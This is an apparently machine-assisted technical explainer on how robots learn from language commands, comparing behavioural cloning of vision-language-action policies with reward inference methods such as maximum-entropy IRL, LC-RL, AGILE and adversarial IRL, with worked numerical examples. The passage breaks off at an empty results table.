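Unrelated commands do hurt performance when the scene alone doesn't show which task to do. When Jiang and colleagues gave π0.5 unrelated sentences as commands, its success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal suite, but only from 98.8% to 66.4% on Spatial. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* also concludes from earlier studies that policies trained on LIBERO will switch between tasks on command in the Goal suite. These findings fit the training-data explanation that policies learn to use the command where they need it to predict the action.

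Results from tests with rephrased commands are harder to interpret, because a policy that ignores language would do equally well with any wording. A high score could therefore mean good understanding or none. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrote LIBERO's commands and tested ten models. Success rates fell by about 25 percentage points on average, less than for most of the visual changes it tested. *ΔWAM* (2026) reported a success rate of 91.2% on the same kind of rewording.

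Tests on real robots give better evidence. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 to pick up a cup, then asked it for a cube or a basketball, neither of which was in this training data. It succeeded with the cube in five of ten attempts and with the basketball in six of ten. Four of the five failures with the cube came from the shortcut, so the robot could probably have done better.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on commands that contradicted its training data. In the data, robots cleared up by putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, so the researchers told the robot to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. They also told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the data only showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better on both tasks than the company's earlier models, which it could not have done by relying on the scene alone.

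### What helps

The obvious remedy is to train on several tasks in each scene. Fang and colleagues tried a small version of this on a real robot, training π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and up to two of each alternative task. The robot succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts at the alternative tasks with no demonstrations of them, 8 of 40 with one demonstration of each, and 22 of 40 with two.

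Hou and Zhao had less success when they trained on more tasks. Training on one new task raised success on it from 3.75% to 90%. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%, but adding LIBERO's other original tasks cut this to 4%. They fine-tuned on a single graphics card with a method that needs little compute, so a larger training run might do better.

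Training on several tasks per scene can make a policy use the command, but the policy may still learn each command as a label for a memorised action. Guo and colleagues built scenes with up to 16 tasks each and scored the robot's choices separately from its movements. In a scene where the commands combined colours, sizes, shapes and actions, π0.5 chose correctly 100% of the time on its training tasks. With blank commands it scored 17%, so it was using the words. But when the commands combined familiar words in new ways, its score dropped from 100% to 32%. A small test on a real robot showed a similar drop, from 20 successes in 40 attempts on training commands to 6 in 40 on new ones, though the new tasks may also have been harder.

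Collecting demonstrations of every alternative is expensive, so Glossop and colleagues generate them from existing recordings:

1. Find a point where the robot could have done something else, such as turning left instead of right.
2. Ask a VLM for a command that fits the alternative, such as going to a door on the left, and for a simple movement that would begin it ("turn left").
3. Use a small policy, trained only on simple movements, to produce the actions.
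4. Add these to the training data as a different ending to the recording.

The same image now appears with several commands and actions, so the policy has to use the command to predict the action. The researchers tested the trained robot on 27 navigation commands in three places. They report that training on the new data doubled the success rate compared with the original data, an improvement of 27%, presumably meaning percentage points. They found a similar gain for picking up and placing objects.

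Guidance strengthens the command's influence without changing the main policy. The version by Fang and colleagues runs the policy with and without the command and exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a_ℓ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the action predicted without the command, a_ℓ is the action predicted with it, and ω is usually 1.5. Suppose the policy would move the gripper 2 cm left, towards the cup, without a command, and would keep it still when told to pick up the spoon. With ω = 1.5, guidance moves it 1 cm right. On the 50 changed tasks, guidance raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separate model trained only on images supplied a₀. In the real-robot test with two extra demonstrations per alternative, it raised the score from 22 to 30 out of 40.

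Guidance can also hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues found that it cut π0.5's success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. Guo and colleagues tried a standard form of guidance in their 16-task scene, and even a mild setting cut correct choices on training tasks from 94% to 56%. They suggest that when a scene fits many tasks, the prediction without a command is close to a random guess, so exaggerating the difference from it mostly adds noise. Guidance probably works best where the scene strongly suggests one wrong task.

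Zhang and colleagues developed a more selective version that strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct route. When they moved the target objects in the Object suite, this version raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining, and success on the original tasks fell only to 95.2%. In one task, the robot went from never reaching the moved milk to reaching it in 46 of 50 attempts, so it already had the necessary motor skill. Success rose less, from 29.6% to 34.3%, when the command changed but the scene did not.

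The evidence for joint training on web data is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 could still locate objects by name after its robot training, while π0 had largely lost this ability. Web data in π0.5's training may be one reason, but the two models differ in other ways. Guo and colleagues tested whether joint training helps more directly, with a robot policy built on Qwen3-VL, a VLM that correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects in their scene. When they swapped the objects' positions, the policy chose correctly only 6% of the time, and continuing to train it on questions about images did not improve this score.

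## How can a reward be inferred from commands paired with demonstrations?

Reward grounding can use the same demonstrations and commands as behavioural cloning, but the model is trained to infer the goal of the actions. If someone says "go to the fruit bowl" and drives the robot through the hall to the kitchen table, the method has to infer that the goal was to reach the bowl and that the hall was only on the way. Early systems made this easier by choosing from a short list of possible goals.

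### Matching words to a list of goals

*Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions* (Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2012) uses Cleanup World, a simulated grid of coloured rooms with toys that the robot can push. Cleanup World's designers wrote true-or-false tests, such as whether a room is green or whether a toy is in a particular room, and built reward functions from them. One reward function gives 1 when a star-shaped toy is in a green room and −1 otherwise.

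The paper outlines a large system with a grammar-based parser, but its results come from a simplified version called Model 0. For every candidate reward Rⱼ and every word wₖ, Model 0 has a probability Pr(wₖ | Rⱼ), the chance that a word in a command for that task is wₖ. The commands aren't labelled with the right reward, so the system fills in the missing labels with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps.

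The E-step takes each sentence Sᵢ with its trajectory Tᵢ (the recorded sequence of states and actions) and estimates the probability that the demonstrator was pursuing reward Rⱼ:

zⱼᵢ ∝ Pr(Rⱼ) · Pr(Tᵢ | Rⱼ) · ∏ₖ Pr(wₖ | Rⱼ)

The first factor is how common the task is. The second is how likely the recorded movements would be if Rⱼ were the goal. To calculate it, the system solves the task for Rⱼ and assumes that the demonstrator usually takes good actions but sometimes worse ones. The third is the product of the probabilities of the words in the sentence.

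The M-step uses these estimates to update the word probabilities:

Pr(wₖ | Rⱼ) ∝ (Σ zⱼᵢ over sentences containing wₖ + ε) / (Σᵢ N(Sᵢ) zⱼᵢ + ε)

N(Sᵢ) is the number of words in the sentence, and ε is a small number that keeps the probability of an unseen word above zero. The more likely a sentence is to belong to Rⱼ, the more it adds to the counts for Rⱼ.

Suppose the command is "push the star into the green room", and the word probabilities do not yet favour either of two goals: moving the star into the room or only entering it. In the demonstration, the robot goes around behind the star before heading for the green room. That path might have a probability of 0.02 under the first goal and 0.001 under the second. If the two goals are equally common, the E-step gives the first a probability of 0.02/0.021, or about 95%. The M-step then counts "push" and "star" mainly towards that goal. In the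 next round, these words help the system interpret other demonstrations whose paths alone could fit either goal.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues trained Model 0 on six sentences, three for taking the star to the green room and three for just going there. They then gave it two new commands.

| Command | Probability under "take the star to the green room" | Probability under "go to the green room" |
|---|---|---|
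| "Go to green room" | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| "Go with the star to green" | 8.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.10 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first command fits the correct goal almost 480 times better than the wrong one. The second fits the wrong goal about 25 times better, so the robot goes to the green room and leaves the star behind. The researchers attribute this error to the model's reliance on word frequencies, here that of "go", because the model ignores what the words mean and how the sentence uses them. Presumably "go" was common in the training sentences for one task and rare or absent in the other's, so it outweighed "star".

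Model 0 also ignores word order, because a product is the same in any order. "Take the yellow chair to the red room" and "take the red chair to the yellow room" contain the same words, so the model would choose the same reward for both, however much training data it had.

### Translating commands into reward templates

The 2015 system by MacGlashan and colleagues handled this better by treating the reward function as a sentence in a foreign language. A closely related paper by MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, gives a worked example. "Take the yellow chair to the red room" translates into

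blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room

The first three words are a template, or "lifted" reward function. It gives 1 when some movable object is in some room, without specifying which object or which room. The remaining words are constraints that identify them. When the robot receives the command, it looks for a yellow object and a red room in its current building.

*Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti et al., 2017) explains why the template is needed. Suppose the blue room is listed as room1 in the training building, and the system learns to connect "blue room" with room1. If room1 is green in the next building, the robot will go to the wrong place. A constraint that the room must be blue works in both buildings.

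The translator was IBM Model 2, a statistical model from the early 1990s that researchers had developed for French and English. It learns which words translate which, and which positions in one sentence tend to correspond to which positions in the other. The positions help it work out that the first colour in the command belongs to the chair and the second to the room. The system then combines the translation with what is possible in the scene:

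Pr(t | e, s) ∝ Σₗ Pr(l | s) Pr(t | s, l) Σ꜀ Pr(c | s, l, t) Pr(e | l, c)

Here e is the English command, s is the starting state, t is a specific task, l is a template and c is a set of constraints. Only the last factor comes from the translator. The others rule out templates, objects and constraints that don't fit the scene, so the robot can sometimes follow a command that it only partly understands. In a small test, one of the researchers trained the system with rewards and punishments instead of demonstrations. It correctly interpreted "take the purple bag to the blue room" without having encountered a purple bag before. There was only one object to move, so the system only had to recognise the type of task and the colour of the room.

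According to the notes with MacGlashan's published code, *commandsToTasks*, inverse reinforcement learning first estimates the probability that each candidate task is the one being demonstrated. The translator then trains on the command paired with every candidate task, weighted by these probabilities. A demonstration that fits two tasks equally well therefore counts half towards each. Accuracy was about 85% on a set of crowdsourced commands, according to the notes, but the system had been trained on those same commands.

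The translator is a replaceable part. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2014), in *Translating English to Reward Functions*, had already tried two language models with the same model of tasks, and Arumugam and colleagues found that neural networks inferred reward functions more accurately than IBM Model 2. (They trained the networks on commands labelled with the correct reward function, which is an easier problem than learning from demonstrations.)

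The 2015 system could transfer to new environments and to a different robot because, with this design, only the planner's work changes. Arumugam and colleagues add that the new robot must represent tasks in the same way. For example, a robot that can't detect whether a block is in a room can't use a reward that depends on that information.

The main limitation is that someone must write each test in advance. Without a test for spills, for example, the system cannot translate "wipe up the spill". *Learning to Ground Natural Language Instructions to Plans* (Gopalan, 2019) describes writing such goal conditions as labour-intensive.

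### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

To do without the list, engineers need a way to adjust a reward function with many parameters until it explains the demonstrations. The standard method comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They were modelling how people drive and find their way, using data they called "inherently noisy and imperfect", so they didn't want to assume that every route was the best one. Their method gives each trajectory τ the probability

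p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′

r(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely. One whose reward is lower by 1 is about 37% as likely, since exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. (This formula assumes that each action has a predictable result. A variant called maximum causal entropy covers actions with random results.)

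The exponential follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the demonstrators' trajectories have certain average features f̄, such as the number of steps on carpet. Many probability distributions over trajectories would match these averages. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and choosing the one with the highest entropy avoids assumptions that the data do not support. The problem is to

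maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ p(τ) = 1

Lagrange multipliers, the usual tool for maximising under constraints, give log p(τ) = θ·f(τ) + constant, where θ contains one multiplier for each feature. Taking the exponential of both sides makes p(τ) proportional to exp(θ·f(τ)), so θ·f(τ) serves as the reward. Later methods replace this weighted sum with a neural network and keep the exponential.

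Training then looks for the parameters θ that make the N demonstrations as probable as possible on average:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ r_θ(τᵢ) − log Z(θ)

Raising the reward of the demonstrated trajectories increases the first term, but raising the reward of everything increases log Z too. The gradient of log Z is

∇ log Z = Σ (exp(r_θ(τ)) / Z) ∇r_θ(τ) = Σ p_θ(τ) ∇r_θ(τ)

This is the average of ∇r_θ(τ) over the trajectories that the current reward predicts. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards at its steps, so the terms can be grouped by state and action:

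∇L = Σ (ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)) ∇r_θ(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a

ρ_D(s, a) is how often the demonstrators took action a in state s, and ρ_θ(s, a) is how often someone following the current reward would be expected to. Training raises the reward where the demonstrators went more often than predicted and lowers it where they went less often. When the two sets of visits match, the gradient is zero and training stops.

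### Two beds

Suppose a house has two beds, A and B, with one route to each and both routes the same length. Four people receive the command "go to the bed". Three drive the robot to A and one drives it to B. If the only rewards are r_A and r_B for arriving, the model predicts A with probability

p(A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With both rewards at zero, the predicted probability of A is 50%. The demonstrators chose A 75% of the time, so the gradient is +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. A step of size 1 moves the rewards to 0.25 and −0.25 and the prediction to 62%. The next gradient is about half as large, and the updates shrink until the prediction reaches 75%. At that point exp(r_A − r_B) = 3, so the gap between the rewards is ln 3, or about 1.10.

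The demonstrations determine only this gap. Rewards of 1.10 and 0 fit them perfectly, but so do 101.10 and 100, or 0 and −1.10. The reward for A therefore doesn't measure how good A is in absolute terms. If all four people had chosen A, the data wouldn't determine the gap either, because a larger one would always fit slightly better. Engineers would then have to stop training at some point or add a penalty for large rewards.

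### Different rewards, same behaviour

The two beds are a simple case of a general problem, which is that many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good. The maximum-entropy model avoids that answer because, with a zero reward, it predicts aimless wandering, which fits purposeful demonstrations badly, but other ambiguities remain.

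Demonstrations don't determine the scale of the reward when we don't know how careful the demonstrator is. Suppose p(τ) is proportional to exp(βr(τ)), where β is higher for a more careful person. The two-bed data determine only the product β(r_A − r_B), which is 1.10. They fit a careless person with a reward gap of 1.10 and a β of 1 just as well as a careful person with a gap of 0.11 and a β of 10.

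Two rewards can also have the same best route when one of them adds hints along the way. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and let the hint for moving from s to s′ be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. In the discounted total for a trajectory, the Φ terms for all states between the first and last cancel. If Φ is zero at the end, the remaining term depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every route from there. A reward with hints of this form all the way to the bed therefore has the same best route as a reward given only on arrival.

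A learned reward can include hints, such as "moving closer to the bed is good", that don't change the best behaviour in the training house. But if the reward can depend on the robot's actions, the hint can become "turning left at this door is good", which explains the demonstrations equally well. In a mirror image of the house, turning left would take the robot away from the bed, while moving closer to the bed would still be right. The advantage of rewards in a new place therefore depends on whether the learned reward describes the goal rather than the route.

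Mistakes by the demonstrators add to the problem. The maximum-entropy model handles random mistakes well because it makes a detour less probable, not impossible. But it treats consistent mistakes as preferences. If three of the four people drove to bed A because bed B was hidden behind a door, the fitted gap would still be 1.10. More demonstrations in the same house would reinforce the error, but demonstrations in a house where both beds are easy to see could correct it.

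### Learning a reward from images and words

Fu and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to train a neural network that scores a camera view against a command, with no hand-written list of goals. They call the method language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL). It works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations and a command for each task. Fu and colleagues used commands of the form "go to X" and "move X to Y", with ten demonstrations per task.
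2. Start with an untrained reward network r_θ(o, a, ℓ).
3. Pick a training task at random, with its house, demonstrations and command.
4. Solve the task exactly under the current reward. The network scores every state in the house, and a planning method called Q-iteration repeats the calculation below until the values settle:

   q(s, a) = r_θ(o(s), a, ℓ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, a))

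   The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The resulting policy takes each action with probability exp(q(s, a) − V(s)).
5. Calculate how often this policy would visit each state. Start with the probabilities of the starting states and carry them forward one step at a time:

   ρₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ ρₜ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summed over s and a

Adding up the steps gives the expected visits.
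6. Subtract the expected visits from the demonstrated visits, and use the difference to update the network, as in the gradient above.
7. Return to step 3 with another task.

At first, the policy in step 4 is close to random. For the command "go to the cup", the demonstrations end near the cup far more often than this policy does, so the update raises the score of views with a cup nearby. The next task might be "go to the laptop" in the same house. The view of the cup should now get a low score, and the network can only fit both tasks if it uses the command. Some policies had been able to ignore their commands because each scene nearly always came with the same task. This dataset avoided that problem because it had 1,413 tasks in 76 houses, or almost 19 per house on average.

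The network receives four small images, one for each compass direction. One part turns the images into a list of 32 numbers, and another turns the command into a list of the same length. The network multiplies the two lists number by number and turns the result into a single score. This lets the command control how much each number in the image list affects the score. If one number is high whenever a cup is in view, the word "cup" can make it matter and the word "laptop" can suppress it. The general formula allows the reward to depend on the action, but this network doesn't receive the action as input, so it can't learn to reward an action such as turning left.

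Two features of the experiment made the problem easier than it would be for a household robot. The images gave the type of object at each point instead of its colour, so the network didn't have to learn what a cup looks like. The demonstrations came from a planner that knew the correct reward, so the experiment didn't test how well the method works when people make mistakes in their demonstrations.

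The learned rewards still had flaws. A common one was rewarding the robot for carrying an object to its destination without putting it down. The rewards also contained small random variations, which Fu and colleagues attribute to how IRL works. When the reward at the goal is large, small errors elsewhere hardly change the best route, so training does little to remove them. These errors barely affect an exact planner, but a robot that learns by trial and error may follow them for a long time before it finds the goal.

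### Why training needs the dynamics and scoring does not

The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) appear in steps 4 and 5 because the expected visits depend on the layout of the house. Suppose there were three equally long routes to bed A and one to bed B. Someone with no preference who picked a route at random would arrive at A three times out of four. The same four demonstrations that gave a gap of 1.10 would then give a gap of zero. Without the floor plan, training can't distinguish a preference for A from the effect of more routes leading there.

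The reward network doesn't contain P, so a robot can use it in an unmapped building. The network can also work across houses because its input is images. A cup looks much the same in two houses, even though the tenth square on one floor plan has nothing to do with the tenth square on the other.

Fu and colleagues argue that requiring the dynamics in training isn't much of a restriction indoors, because engineers can map a laboratory or a set of training houses. But it does limit the size of the problem, because Q-iteration's running time grows with the cube of the number of states, and every update requires a new solution. The researchers allowed only one movable object per task, with two places to put it, so the number of states only tripled. They also made the reward calculations 10 to 100 times faster by reusing the network's score whenever the same image came up again. The living room,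 for example, looks the same whether the cup is in the kitchen or the bathroom.

### Using the command to rule out rewards

A robot arm moves through continuous space, so there is no finite list of states over which to solve the problem exactly. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) keeps the maximum-entropy objective but estimates the normalizing constant Z from a sample of trajectories. It also uses the command to reduce ambiguity in the demonstrations.

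In their setting, an arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. If it curves around the laptop, the demonstrator may want it to avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or do both. LC-RL takes the command as an input but can still latch on to the wrong explanation when it has few examples. Hwang and colleagues therefore ask a large language model (LLM) which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene matter for the command. For "stay away from the laptop", these are the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Training then minimises

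J = L_IRL + λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|, summed over states s and numbers j

L_IRL is the usual IRL loss (the negative log probability of the demonstrations), mⱼ is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty grows when random changes to an irrelevant number change the reward. A reward for staying close to the person would change with the person's position, so the penalty steers training away from it.

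A vague command such as "stay away" needs another step, in which an LLM compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points to work out what the arm was avoiding. On commands for six simple preferences, the LLM's suggestions included the right meaning 76% of the time.

In simulation, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than LC-RL to pick the better of two trajectories equally well. When the LLM chose which numbers were irrelevant, the penalty also worked better than deleting those numbers, probably because a wrong deletion can't be corrected. Two experts then gave 1,200 demonstrations by guiding a real arm by hand. With the LLM's choices, the gap between the trajectories the new rewards picked and the best available ones was 45% smaller than with LC-RL. This is an easier test than controlling a robot, since the rewards only had to pick from recorded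 trajectories.

### Training a classifier against the policy

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), a method that doesn't need known dynamics. It uses instructions paired with pictures of the finished task rather than full demonstrations. For example, a picture might show a red circle directly above a blue square on a small grid.

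AGILE trains a policy and a classifier together. The classifier D(c, s) estimates the probability that state s satisfies instruction c.

1. The policy receives an instruction and acts, and the system stores the states it reaches.
2. The classifier trains to give high values to the example goal states and low values to the policy's states. Its loss is the average of −log D(c, s) over the examples plus the average of −log(1 − D(c, s)) over the policy's states.
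3. The policy receives a reward of 1 in any state where D(c, s) is above 0.5, and 0 elsewhere. RL uses these rewards to improve it.

The steps repeat throughout training. AGILE needs no map because it relies on a policy that is still being trained, instead of solving each task exactly as LC-RL does.

As the policy improves, more of its states satisfy the instruction, but the classifier still trains on them as failures. The classifier gets worse at recognising success, and then the policy gets worse too. To prevent this, Bahdanau and colleagues rank the policy's states by the classifier's score and leave out the top ones, which are the most likely to be successes. Leaving out 75% worked best. When they left out fewer, the policy learned faster at first, but its performance started to fall after 100 to 200 million steps.

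In the first 20 million steps, 20% to 50% of the classifier's rewards were mistakes, given for states that didn't satisfy the instruction. The researchers suggest that these easy rewards helped the policy learn. The policy learned more easily with AGILE than when the same RL algorithm trained it with the true reward, which it received only for completing the task perfectly.

AGILE can also learn goals that would be tedious to define in code. In one test, the instructions asked for arrangements of blocks, such as a line or a circle, in any position and orientation. About 390 million states were correct, and the researchers trained on 100,000 examples without writing a reward function. People then judged 200 attempts. The policy built the right shape in 92% of attempts with four blocks on the grid, but in only 24% with four more blocks of another colour, which tended to get in the way.

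### Why the classifier may not work elsewhere

AGILE is based on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method that trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's. If the classifier sees equal numbers of examples from each, its best possible output is

D(s) = p_demo(s) / (p_demo(s) + p_policy(s))

where p_demo and p_policy are how often each reaches state s. This depends on the policy as well as on the goal. In the house with two beds, the demonstrators choose A 75% of the time. As the policy changes, so does the classifier:

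| How often the policy goes to A | D at bed A | D at bed B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.71 |

At first, the classifier scores A higher and pushes the policy towards it. Once the policy matches the demonstrators, the classifier scores A and B equally, even though the demonstrators chose A three times as often. If the policy chooses A too often, the classifier scores B higher. The IRL reward for the same data settles at 1.10 higher for A than for B. A GAIL classifier corrects one policy during training. As Fu and colleagues point out, if engineers freeze it and use it to train a robot in another house, they have no guarantee that the robot will behave as the demonstrators would.

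AGILE's classifier is less exposed to this problem. Its positive examples are all finished tasks, and the filter removes many of the policy's successes from the negative examples, so it's closer to an ordinary detector of success. But the negative examples still come only from states the policy has recently visited. In a new building, a robot may see views unlike any of them, and some could score above 0.5 by accident. RL would then train the robot to seek out those views. An IRL reward can also give wrong scores to unfamiliar views.

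Bahdanau and colleagues tested whether a frozen classifier was still useful after the dynamics changed. They made the red squares on the grid immovable, which left nearly all the tasks possible but ruled out some of the usual solutions. The policy's success rate on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. Further training with the frozen classifier raised it to 69%, so the classifier still provided a useful reward. However, the appearance of the grid and blocks did not change. Fu and colleagues tested rewards in unfamiliar houses, where a GAIL classifier trained with an exact planner did worse than LC-RL, although the two had done equally well in the training houses.

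## Which approach transferred better when the two were compared directly?

In the most direct comparison, from 2019, Fu and colleagues trained a reward model and a cloned policy on the same simulated houses, then tested both in new ones. The reward model did much better, but only when a planner given the new house's layout chose the actions.

### The test in new houses

Fu and colleagues trained on 1,004 of their 1,413 tasks. Another 236 took place in the same houses but combined objects and places in new ways, and the last 173 took place in houses that were not in the training data. There were 14 objects in all. About half of the tasks had "go to" commands and the rest had "move" commands, and the robot had 30 steps to finish each one.

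The cloned policy was compared with four rewards, which came from LC-RL, AGILE's classifier, GAIL-Exact (a GAIL classifier trained with an exact planner) and the model fitted to the correct reward values. That last model showed the best result that could be hoped for. An exact planner found the actions for each reward. The figures are success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
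|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| GAIL-Exact | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| LC-RL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward fitted to the true one | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

The cloned policy's success rate fell by almost four-fifths from the training tasks to the new houses, while LC-RL's fell by slightly less than half. In the new houses, the cloned policy completed 17.2% of the "go to" tasks and none of the "move" tasks. LC-RL's lead over cloning is much too large to be due to chance. Its lead over GAIL-Exact is less certain because it is only about 14 of the 173 tasks.

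The model fitted to the true reward beat LC-RL by 29 percentage points in new houses. So inferring the reward from demonstrations lowered performance more than moving the fitted model to new houses, which lowered it by about 20 points.

The learned rewards often gave the robot credit before it had put an object down, and Fu and colleagues say this shows up in much lower scores on "move" tasks than on "go to" tasks. Their results only partly agree, since LC-RL completed fewer "move" tasks than "go to" tasks in new houses (32.1% against 39.4%) but more of them on new tasks in familiar houses (56.7% against 47.8%). Some failures may have come from ambiguous commands, since a house could have two beds and the robot could not ask which one the speaker meant.

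### What happened without a planner

The point of a transferable reward is that a robot can use it in a house nobody has mapped. Fu and colleagues tested this by replacing the planner with DQN, which had to learn each task in the house itself, with or without hints about which moves were good. These are the results in new houses:

| Reward | Exact planner | DQN with hints | DQN alone |
|---|---|---|---|
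| LC-RL | 36.4% | 14.9% | 8.0% |
| Fitted to the true reward | 65.7% | 57.5% | 9.2% |

With DQN alone, LC-RL lost its advantage over the cloned policy (8.0% against 8.5%). The main obstacle was exploration, as in the training houses. It can't have been the quality of the reward, because a much better reward did hardly any better.

The hints are an example of potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. They have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. This form leaves the best policy unchanged, but simpler hints can change it. If a robot got +1 for every step towards the fruit bowl and lost nothing for stepping away, it could earn more by walking back and forth than by arriving.

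Fu and colleagues set each potential to the state's optimal value, the number that a planner calculates by working backwards from the goal. Two, three and four actions from the fruit bowl, these values are 9.90, 9.80 and 9.70. A robot that is three actions away would get these hints:

| Move | Hint |
|---|---|
| One step closer | 0.99 × 9.90 − 9.80 = 0 |
| Into a wall | 0.99 × 9.80 − 9.80 ≈ −0.10 |
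| One step further away | 0.99 × 9.70 − 9.80 ≈ −0.20 |

The robot is now penalized immediately for every wrong move, so it can learn without first reaching the bowl by chance. But the hints require knowing the dynamics, because the number of actions from each square to the bowl depends on the walls and doors. A robot that had these values wouldn't need RL at all. Fu and colleagues included the hints to show how hard the RL problem is even with a good reward, not as a practical method.

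The hints helped the fitted reward far more than they helped LC-RL. The researchers attribute this to noise in the rewards learned by IRL. Suppose a learned reward wrongly gives 0.2 per step for standing by a window. Over 30 steps this adds up to about 5, less than the 10 at the bowl, so an exact planner would still choose the bowl. A robot that hasn't found the bowl yet may learn to stay by the window, and the hint of −0.10 for not moving is too small to make it leave. This explanation works best if the hints were calculated from the true reward, because hints calculated from the noisy reward would already have accounted for its errors. The paper does not specify which reward was used.

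Language can also supply hints without a map. *PixL2R*, a paper on rewards computed from camera images, describes an earlier model called LEARN that estimates whether a robot's actions so far are related to the command and turns that estimate into a shaping reward. According to *PixL2R*, LEARN used only how often the robot had taken each action, so it couldn't account for the parts of a command that depend on the state, such as how to handle a particular object.

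### Was the 2019 comparison fair?

The planner had much more information than the cloned policy. It had a map of where every move in the new house would lead, and it could score the view from every square before the robot moved. Suppose the robot starts in a hallway with three doors and the fruit bowl is behind one of them. The planner can score the views inside all three rooms, but the cloned policy receives only the view from the hallway and has no memory of where it has been. Even a perfect policy would have to guess which door to take, so the gap between 36.4% and 8.5% reflects the planner's map as well as its reward function.

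The choice of network probably also favoured reward learning. Fu and colleagues gave the cloned policy the same network design as the reward model, and they had picked that design from nine candidates by how well it worked for reward learning. A network designed for navigation might have produced a better cloned policy.

In other respects, the cloned policy had advantages over LC-RL. It trained on the exact probability of every action under the optimal policy, while LC-RL had only ten sample routes per task. It also received two inputs that the reward model did not: the direction the robot was facing and whether it was holding the object. Yet it scored only 40.3% on its training tasks, in houses where it could have memorised the location of everything, so it was already performing poorly before it was tested in new houses. Fu and colleagues suspect that a single policy struggles to learn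 many houses at once from commands that name only a goal, because it has to learn how each command relates to each layout without guidance.

The experiment is good evidence that a learned reward generalizes to a new house better than a cloned policy does. It is poor evidence that a robot using that reward would act better in an unmapped house, because there DQN trained on the reward did no better than cloning, even though it could practise in the house and the cloned policy could not.

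Later work on IRL makes the same comparison without language. In a worked example from *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), a cloned policy can behave meaninglessly in a new environment. The alternative is to plan again from an inferred reward, which also assumes that the planner knows the new environment.

### Human instructions in real buildings

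Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, criticised the 2019 work for using template commands and relying on exact planning. They used the Room-to-Room dataset, in which a simulated robot moves between viewpoints in photographs of 90 real buildings. People wrote the instructions, which average 29 words and describe a route, such as "Head indoors and take the hallway to the living room." The robot succeeds if it stops within three metres of the right place. The training set had 14,025 instructions for 61 buildings, and the test in new buildings had 2,349 instructions for 11 others.

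Exact planning was impractical at this scale, so Zhou and Small used adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a policy and a classifier together without known dynamics. The classifier estimates the probability that a move came from a demonstration:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s, ℓ)), where f = g(s, a, ℓ) + γh(s′, ℓ) − h(s, ℓ)

Here g is the learned reward, and the terms with h have the same form as the hints above. They let the classifier store hints about the route separately, so g is freer to describe the goal. The formula also contains π, the probability that the current policy would make the move, so in principle f avoids the GAIL classifier's weakness of having to change as the policy improves.

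By itself, this method was no better than cloning. To improve it, Zhou and Small trained a "goal generator" that does the reverse of following instructions: it takes a route and writes an instruction for it. A random input lets it describe the same route in several ways. They used it for three things:

1. It writes two more instructions for every demonstration.
2. It describes the routes that the policy takes during training. If the robot was told to go to the bedroom but walked to the kitchen, the generator might write "walk down the hallway and stop near the stove". The route then becomes a correct example of following that instruction.
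3. The policy practises on these new instructions as well as the original ones.

On its own, the second step lowered success in familiar buildings from 44.9% to 42.7%. Generated instructions appeared only among the positive examples, so the classifier learned to reward any action paired with one. Adding the first step put generated instructions among the negative examples too, and success rose to 50.4%. With all three steps, it reached 53.0%.

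| Method | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
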